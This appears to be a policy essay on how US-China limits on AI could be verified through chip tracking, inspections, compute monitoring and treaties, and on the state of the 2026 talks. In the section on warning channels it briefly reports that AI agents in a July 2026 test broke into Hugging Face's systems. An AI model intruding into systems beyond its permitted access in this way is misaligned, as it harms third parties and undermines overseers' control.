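Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centers. Secret sites may be hard to detect, and several small ones may be able to train a model together, but only a few factories make advanced chips. A register could record each chip at the factory and every sale after that. For a treaty with China, monitors would also need access to the factories that make Huawei's chips.

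A new register can't account for chips that have already disappeared. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would fill 66 clusters the size of the one in the example. A treaty could offer an amnesty to owners who declare smuggled chips, but the verifier would still have to decide how many undeclared chips it could tolerate.

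Satellite images can help find large construction sites, but Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to stronger methods. At the power draw of H100s, the hidden cluster would need about 12.5 megawatts before cooling, which is well within the range of an ordinary data center. Power meters inside a declared site are more useful because electricity use limits how much computing the chips could have done. If the owner says half the chips were idle but the meter shows too much power use for that, inspectors can ask about the discrepancy.

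### Sending people

Inspectors could visit declared data centers immediately, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Governments that badly wanted an agreement could therefore reach one before better tools were ready, but they would have to reveal more secrets.

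Inspections take a lot of labor, and visits alone can't provide continuous monitoring, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The paper also cites a proposed scale of AI audits whose highest level combines surprise visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Counting chips is much easier than an audit at that level, which the scale's creators describe as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

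*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a study from the think tank IAPS, proposes physical visits only for high-risk exports. Remote video tours are cheaper but easier to stage, and AI can now produce fake video.

Export controls show that it also matters who inspects. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports that Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept in-person checks, but that these are often done by local salespeople, who have a reason to keep the customer happy. It adds that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. Inspectors from a rival state wouldn't have a sale to protect, but they would have a strong reason to spy. Managed access rules at chemical plants let the host cover equipment and log off computers. Such rules would work quite well for counting chips, but not for checking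 what the computers are doing.

### Locating a chip from its reply

A chip can help prove its location by answering a signal from a "landmark" server in a known place. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, a code stored on the chip that identifies it, and the server measures the delay. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most about 2,000 km in total, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

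A quick reply from a chip is good evidence that it is near, because network detours and slow processing can only make it seem farther away than it is. Those delays also mean that a slow reply proves little. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of it, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip therefore can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore. Officials would need a much closer server and a shorter time limit to rule out China for a chip near the Chinese border, such as one in northern Vietnam.

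IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* distinguishes showing that a chip isn't in a forbidden country from confirming its exact place in a register. The first task is narrower, but it is enough to catch much smuggling and reveals less about the owner. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report that Google already uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft.

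The main security problem is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key, and the replies would then no longer show where that chip is. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. It would need similar accuracy on many thousands of chips, because a 1% error rate at a 10,000-chip site would mean about 100 mistakes per check.

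### Does the industry think tracking is feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

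Foster, who wants the law to pass, designed computer chips in his earlier career as a physicist. In 2025, independent experts told Reuters they agreed with him that much of the technology was already available. Nvidia itself had called software location checks "technically feasible to develop", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill.

Nvidia also sells software that does part of this checking. Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it before its release as optional software that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Nvidia confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip was in but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling.

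Nvidia made its tracking software compulsory for some foreign cloud companies on November 30, 2026. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) says the requirement applies to AI cloud providers that rent out Nvidia's chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says it applies only to some overseas providers that specialize in AI. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia says it will also check customers' sites after delivery.

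In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that signals from the chip were the cheapest tracking method the bill allows, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. The alternatives are inspections and sworn statements by companies. MIT Technology Review also considers signals the hardest of these methods to evade. If both judgments are right, the industry's best remaining argument is that nobody has tested the method worldwide against people trying to defeat it.

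That argument has some merit, because Fleet Intelligence works only when a data center installs it and stays connected, which a smuggler wouldn't do. But a chip that fails to report when it should would give officials a warning sign they don't have today. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, concedes that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware but argues that a large smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that a firmware update would be enough, since the chips already have the hardware they need to communicate.

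Tracking can therefore show only which country a cooperating data center's chips are in. Nvidia has also questioned whether it is needed. In October the company called the known diversion of chips insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's count, which puts the diversion documented in indictments and press investigations alone at nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China had acquired legally or made itself.

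Hoefer (2025) raises a stronger objection in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would give the same result in both cases, so it does nothing about rented computing power. He also expects the paperwork and false alarms to fall mostly on honest companies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues instead, in its discussion of export controls, that reliable location reports would save honest owners work by giving them an easy way to prove that their chips haven't moved.

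### Watching the work from outside the chip

To learn what chips are doing without inspecting their software, a verifier can measure the data they exchange or the power they use. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange gradients, the corrections they make to the model's weights, while chips that answer questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart therefore consider it promising to limit how fast data can leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the outside.

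Suppose the group produces 400 kilobytes of text per second and the outside link carries one megabyte per second. The link can easily carry the text, but the gradients for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, come to 200 gigabytes and would take more than two days to send once. A training run needs many thousands of such exchanges. The bandwidth limit is also fairly private, because inspectors have to check the cables and equipment but not the code.

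Verifiers could also fingerprint all the traffic in and out of a data center. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to fingerprint traffic at the link between a data center's clusters and the outside world. The owner can keep the traffic private, and the verifier can later use the fingerprints to check that any records it asks to see are the originals. The design avoids processors that both sides would have to trust, which matters because each country might suspect the other of tampering with them. Fingerprints don't show whether the traffic was permitted, so the verifier still needs a way to examine some of it.

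Power use is a less direct clue. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, from November 2026, tests whether the electric current flowing into a chip can confirm what the owner says the chip is doing. The researcher recorded the current in an Nvidia H200 during training, inference and work unrelated to AI, and hid some training among work declared as inference. This is the right kind of test because it includes deception, but a government has far more ways to disguise its work than one researcher can try on one chip. Scher and Thiergart expect power readings alone to be unreliable against such an opponent, although a temporary look at the real code would help the verifier learn what honest work looks like.

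### Re-running a sample

A data center could keep a log of every job and let the verifier repeat a few at random. If the results match the log, those entries were probably genuine. The verifier then adds up the time the genuine jobs took and checks whether enough is left over for a forbidden training run.

The sample can be surprisingly small. At the 100,000-chip site, a hidden run of $10^{26}$ operations would use about 8% of a year's computing time. If a share $f$ of the log is false and the verifier repeats $n$ entries, the chance of hitting at least one false entry is

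$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

For $f = 0.08$, 56 entries give a 99% chance. If each entry covers an hour's work on 1,000 chips, repeating all 56 would take less than 0.01% of the site's annual computing time.

The hard part is finding a place to repeat a job. The verifier needs the model and data, so the work has to run in a small data center that both sides have secured against leaks, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The same job also doesn't always give exactly the same results on AI chips, so the two sides would have to agree on how much difference to accept. The unsolved problems that Baker and colleagues list include how to test for code and data designed to pass the check dishonestly.

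A cheat could also leave the hidden run out of the log and declare the chips idle. Baker and colleagues propose both repeating jobs and using power meters or other sensors to estimate the site's total computing. The estimate has to be accurate enough to reveal a hidden run, and at a very large site an error of a few percent may be too much.

### A guarantee processor beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the verifier into the equipment. The design, called a flexHEG, puts an AI chip and its memory inside a sealed enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor, which can inspect everything that passes between the chip and the outside world. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the secret keys, and owners could choose a version that also destroys the chip.

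The guarantee processors in a data center could combine their records into a signed statement that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train. A rival could check the signature without learning the exact number, the model's design or the data. Unlike an inspector, a processor can have access to everything and output only what the rules allow. This would largely remove the trade-off between transparency and security if both sides trusted the hardware.

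Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but warn that early versions may have to compromise on security and handle only simple rules. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Neither estimate includes the time rivals would need to inspect the designs and monitor the factories, which could easily take longer.

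The same hardware could help countries test each other's models. Nvidia's chips already have a protected mode, called confidential computing, in which only approved code can run and outsiders can't read the data. Both sides could approve a safety test and see only the result. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips can resist a state's best attackers, and they point out that nobody yet knows how to measure many of the properties a treaty would need to cover.

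### Back doors and off switches

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that mandatory tracking could create new vulnerabilities in American chips. Hoefer also worries that location reports would help an attacker map sensitive sites. Supporters reply that chips already report their temperature and power use, but this doesn't address the concern about mapping. The Chip Security Act doesn't require a kill switch, but Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a license before connecting.

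The objection is stronger when the state that designs the chip also writes the rules. China has little reason to trust a report that an American chip sends to an American server, and the United States has just as little reason to trust a Huawei chip. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design so that anyone could examine it, but that wouldn't prove that the factory followed it. Baker and colleagues say that scanning a finished chip to compare it with its design is an open research problem. Until someone solves it, separate monitoring devices that both countries have examined look more promising than functions built into the chip, since neither side would have to trust the other's chips completely.

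Updates are another problem for FlexHEGs. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless it installs an update every few months. Whoever approves the updates could then stop every chip by withholding them. The proposed safeguard is to require several states to agree before anyone changes the rules, but that could also let one country block an urgent security fix. Baker and colleagues are wary of any check that can also be used for enforcement, and would want several parties to approve its use. A simple remedy is to have the hardware only report violations and leave the response to governments.

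IAPS hopes that tools developed for export controls could later support international agreements. Smugglers are already trying to evade those controls, so the tools would get a realistic test. But China will remember them as tools for denying it chips, and may reject even a good one for that reason. A joint trial in a few civilian data centers, with hardware from both the US and China, would be better evidence of whether a tool could support a treaty than its record against smugglers.

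### Small clusters and better algorithms

Scher and Thiergart worry that a cheater could split a large training run across sites with about 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers. Limiting outside connections would help at sites the inspectors know about. But some research suggests that developers can train with a hundredth of the usual communication, which would cut the exchange in the earlier example from more than two days to about half an hour.

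Hidden sites need other methods, and Baker and colleagues rely partly on people to find them. The six layers in their plan are security features in the chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. They think each could provide separate evidence of cheating, so a violator would have to defeat all of them. Whistleblower programs need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A government can choose loyal staff and threaten their families. It would find it harder to keep chip suppliers, builders and engineers quiet for the 290 days of the example, though the Soviet germ weapons program stayed largely hidden for years despite its size.

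Better algorithms are a more serious problem. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, a model that takes the hidden cluster 290 days to train this year would take 97 days next year and 32 the year after. By then, quarterly visits would no longer be enough. Governments could lower the limit and inspect more often, but they would gradually end up inspecting sites that belong to universities and ordinary businesses.

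Rivals could also try to restrict research that makes training cheaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check such a rule, and acknowledges that its methods could be misused or help people evade the rule. Research takes far less equipment than a large training run, so inspectors would have to watch much more closely what individual scientists are working on. A government that wanted to suppress its own scientists could use these powers to do so, whatever the treaty said.

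## How close are the United States and China to mutual limits on AI?

The United States and China are not close to a verified mutual limit on AI. In 2026 they agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. American officials also say the two presidents want humans to stay involved in military decisions. None of the published terms limits chips, data centers or training runs, or lets either country inspect the other's. Researchers have proposed such limits in some detail, but neither government has endorsed them.

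### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The talks began in May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing and agreed with President Xi Jinping to hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to South China Morning Post (2026). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint that Chinese officials were worried that the United States didn't regulate its most advanced models enough. Americans often assume that China is the reluctant side on AI safety.

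During Xi's return visit in September, Trump ruled out new guardrails. He wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and said China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The next day, September 25, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. China's statement, a day later, was almost identical, as the quotations in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

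Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most detailed American plans on November 10. He expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could be a useful step toward a limit because both governments would first have to agree on which abilities are dangerous.

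Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new American rule on renting chips abroad took effect. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. The Chinese government's vaguer account said that both countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

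Bessent also described two different rules in the same interview. One requires human involvement in "any military decisions". The other is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Under the second rule, an officer could approve an operation and then leave thousands of targeting decisions to software. The new understanding covers much more than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but it is less precise.

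Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Counting chips would not show compliance, because the evidence is in command software and how officers use it. An officer who approves each of the software's recommendations within seconds would still count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

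On November 20 Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change from September, at least in what he said publicly. But he also promised to keep pushing for data centers in the United States, so he probably didn't mean limits on AI infrastructure.

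| Step | Who announced it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments, September | Teams met before the September summit; outcome of the November round unclear |
| Incident channel | Both governments, September | Agreed, with no public sign that it is working |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent, November 10 | Planned |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, November 20 | Spoken understanding, with no published text or checks |
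| Joint guardrails | Trump, November 20 | No details |
| Inspection of chips or data centers | Nobody | Not among the published terms |

The two governments have moved faster on trade than on AI. Their new Board of Trade first met on November 13, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). VOA noted that Bessent described the incident channel that same week without saying whether it was operating.

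Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to the Russian outlet AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The meeting would be an obvious occasion to explain the guardrails, but trade may take up most of it. The trade truce ends on January 10, and Washington has proposed new duties of up to 20% on Chinese goods. *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026), an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, describes both sides as "stockpiling bargaining chips" before Miami.

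### What a warning channel can do

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A commentary from CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites the incident as a reason for lasting communication between the American and Chinese governments. If an American company's agent accidentally got into a Chinese power grid, a quick warning could keep Beijing from treating the intrusion as an act of war.

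The warning would work only if Beijing believed it, since a government that had ordered a cyberattack could also blame a faulty agent. Beijing might therefore ask for the agent's logs. Those could reveal how the model works and where its owner's defenses are weak, so even a hotline can face the transparency–security trade-off.

The two governments also haven't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without an agreed threshold, each side can decide that an embarrassing incident isn't serious enough to report.

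Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum modeled on the two countries' military talks on dangerous encounters at sea. They argue that such forums last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something practical. The model's main weakness is that the talks can stop during a crisis. China canceled the maritime talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

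Experts in both countries mostly favor small steps. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping U.S.-China framework "unrealistic" and would start with exchanges on safety tests and joint exercises. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, recommends regular exchanges of information in which neither side has to give anything up. Under that proposal, red lines would come later, if at all, and talks on export controls would be separate.

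This approach accounts for how little the two governments trust each other. But talks in which neither side gives anything up can go on for years without producing a limit, while the technology changes every few months.

### An inspection agency and a chips agreement

The policy researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a more ambitious plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025). Each country would regulate its own AI companies, with duties based on how much computing power they use. An International AI Agency would monitor these national systems and certify those that meet a common standard. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips.

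Belfield's plan turns a control that denies access into a conditional offer of access, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that accepted inspectors. It also gives governments a reason to join even if they don't fear AI.

One objection to the plan is that it works best on the countries that matter least. China is building its own chip supply, so the threat of losing imports weakens every year. The International Atomic Energy Agency has also never inspected the arsenals of the nuclear powers. Belfield further proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models together, which Beijing could easily see as an alliance against China. He argues that a joint project would be safer and less adversarial than leaving the work to companies or single states. That may be true for the allies, but China would have no part in it.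 A better answer to the objection is that the proposed agency would mainly check a country's regulators, which a great power might accept more easily than foreign inspectors at every site.

### A treaty to stop the largest training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a much stricter draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and monitor those above $10^{22}$. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a monitored site. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer and let members take drastic action against a state that tried to build it.

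The limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek's V3 model from 2024 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, three times what the treaty would allow, assuming the company's chips reached 30% of their rated speed.

A low limit is also easier to break in secret. The 10,000 hidden chips in the earlier inspection example need 290 days for $10^{26}$ operations, but only about three days for $10^{24}$. Inspectors would probably miss so short a run. A defender of the treaty can reply that the low limit is a safety margin. A run just above it isn't dangerous, and a cheat who wanted a model far beyond today's best would still need many chips for a long time. That reply is convincing as long as better algorithms don't make runs near the limit dangerous.

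The bigger objection is political. Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the will to adopt such a treaty. They offer it as a plan for leaders who come to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. A leader who doesn't believe this would have little reason to give up an enormous industry and accept intrusive controls on research.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects rivals to restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, because they could not risk living under the winner. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and go as far as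 bombing data centers. The threat of sabotage would therefore deter each state from trying.

Hendrycks and his coauthors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this situation. They propose making it more stable by building large data centers away from cities and making clear in advance how rivals would escalate.

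*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) raises the main difficulty with deterrence, which is that satellites can detect missile silos but not a breakthrough in an algorithm. A state could miss a dangerous project, or misread the signs and attack a harmless one. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend deterrence because they think intelligence agencies can follow large AI projects well enough and the alternatives are worse.

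Arnold's argument is stronger, because the threat of sabotage makes observation harder. A state that expects sabotage will bury its data centers, screen its staff and tell outsiders less, so its rivals will have to guess. The American and Israeli attack on Iran's enrichment sites in 2025 is a weak precedent, because Iran, unlike China or the United States, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his coauthors are probably right that leaders will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. That is also a reason for inspections, which would make a mistaken attack less likely.

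Wang has since become more openly worried about the technology itself. In an essay on November 22, 2026, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, according to VOA.

### Slower AI and tighter chip controls

Employees of leading American AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also called for managing how fast the most advanced AI develops, in the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, later made a similar case in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He promised to slow Anthropic's work on its most advanced models so that the company could study their risks. He also asked for more regulation and an international effort led by Washington, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). In the same essay, he repeated his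 call for tighter chip controls on China.

The two demands are compatible if American companies slow down alone for a limited time. Epoch AI put the average American lead at seven months. If American companies stopped completely while Chinese companies kept their present pace, China would catch up after about seven months. If American companies worked at half speed, the lead would last about 14 months. If tighter chip controls added two months to the initial lead, it would last about 18 months at half speed. These periods could be longer, since Chinese companies that learn by copying American models would have less to copy.

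The demands are much harder to combine in an agreement with China, which would have to promise to slow down while the United States tried to keep it behind. The Chinese authorities rejected his essay as "fearmongering" and accused American laboratories of "malicious competition". The essay would have been easier for China to accept if he had stated which Chinese commitments would end the controls.

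Trump rejected the proposal for the opposite reason. He called the warnings of human extinction "a hoax" and said "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he added that "we have to be careful". That position would be hard to reconcile with an international inspectorate, but compatible with joint guardrails that don't limit the pace of development.

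Some members of Congress want to go much further than Trump. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Congress can't make the president negotiate one.

### Leverage or bad faith?

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening export controls in exchange for an AI safety pact with China. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, thinks tighter controls will make even technical talks on safety harder. Both views appear in Domino Theory, a publication on Asian affairs.

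The earlier example of an arms pact helps show why both could be right. Each state gets 4 if both keep the pact and 2 if both build, and inspectors catch four out of five cheats. Suppose China gets 0 if the United States builds alone, and American export controls have a 50% chance of keeping China from building. China's expected result without a pact then falls from 2 to 1. An inspected pact is worth at least 1.6 to China, so it should want one even if it expects the United States to cheat.

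The same controls raise the American result without a pact from 2 to 3.5. If $p$ is the chance that China complies, the United States should accept the pact only if

$$1.6 + 2.4p > 3.5,$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 79%. Without the controls, the threshold was 17%. The controls make China more willing to bargain, but they make the United States less willing. If China builds up its own chip industry and the controls' chance of success falls to 20%, the American threshold falls to about 42%. Washington may therefore become readier to trade the controls away just as they lose their value to Beijing.

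The United States can use an export control as a bargaining chip only if China wants it lifted. Beijing has shown little interest in H200 chips, so letting China buy more of them would be a small concession. Newer chips or chipmaking machines might be worth much more to Beijing.

Chinese officials have good reason to doubt that Washington would make the trade. American leaders defend the controls as a way to stay ahead, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Chinese commentators expected further restrictions even before the September summit, according to Asia Times (2026). Washington could ease this doubt by saying under what conditions it would lift a particular control, but it has not publicly tied any of the chip rules to Chinese steps on AI safety.

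Still, the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. Xi met Trump on the day the remote-access rule took effect, and China extended the suspension of its minerals ban five days later. This is some evidence against Triolo's fear, but only for talks that require little of either side. Beijing might object to the controls much more strongly if Washington asked to inspect Chinese data centers.

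### What each capital would have to give up

How much the United States would have to give up depends on the kind of limit. If both countries had to stay at China's present level of computing power, the five largest American owners would have to shut down more than nine-tenths of their chips, by Epoch AI's count. Freezing each country at its present level would require far less of them but would keep China permanently behind. A limit on the size of a single training run falls between the two, though it would still mainly restrict American companies. Washington would also have to let Chinese inspectors into privately owned data centers and treat its chip controls as negotiable.

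China would have to give up a great deal of secrecy. It would have to declare its chips, including smuggled ones, and let monitors into the factories that make Huawei's chips. Inspectors would also want to visit the university laboratories that work for the Chinese military. At least seven of these have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times. China already admits international chemical weapons inspectors, so it has some experience with rules that protect secrets during inspections.

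An accurate count of China's AI chips could hurt Beijing whether it was high or low. If China had fewer chips than Washington believed, American officials would see less reason to compromise. If it had many more, they would know that chips were getting past export controls and might tighten them. Khrushchev had a similar reason to keep inspectors out when the Soviet arsenal was weak.

Agreeing on the order of the steps would be as difficult as it was in 1946. China can't make a data center's location secret again after revealing it, while the United States could restore its export controls in a day. The two governments could reduce this problem by exchanging small concessions at the same time. For example, each could open one civilian data center for a chip count, and Washington could license a fixed number of advanced chips for the Chinese site on condition that inspectors could return.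 Neither side would lose much if the other cheated. Beijing's lack of interest in the H200 suggests it might refuse even this offer unless the chips were considerably better.
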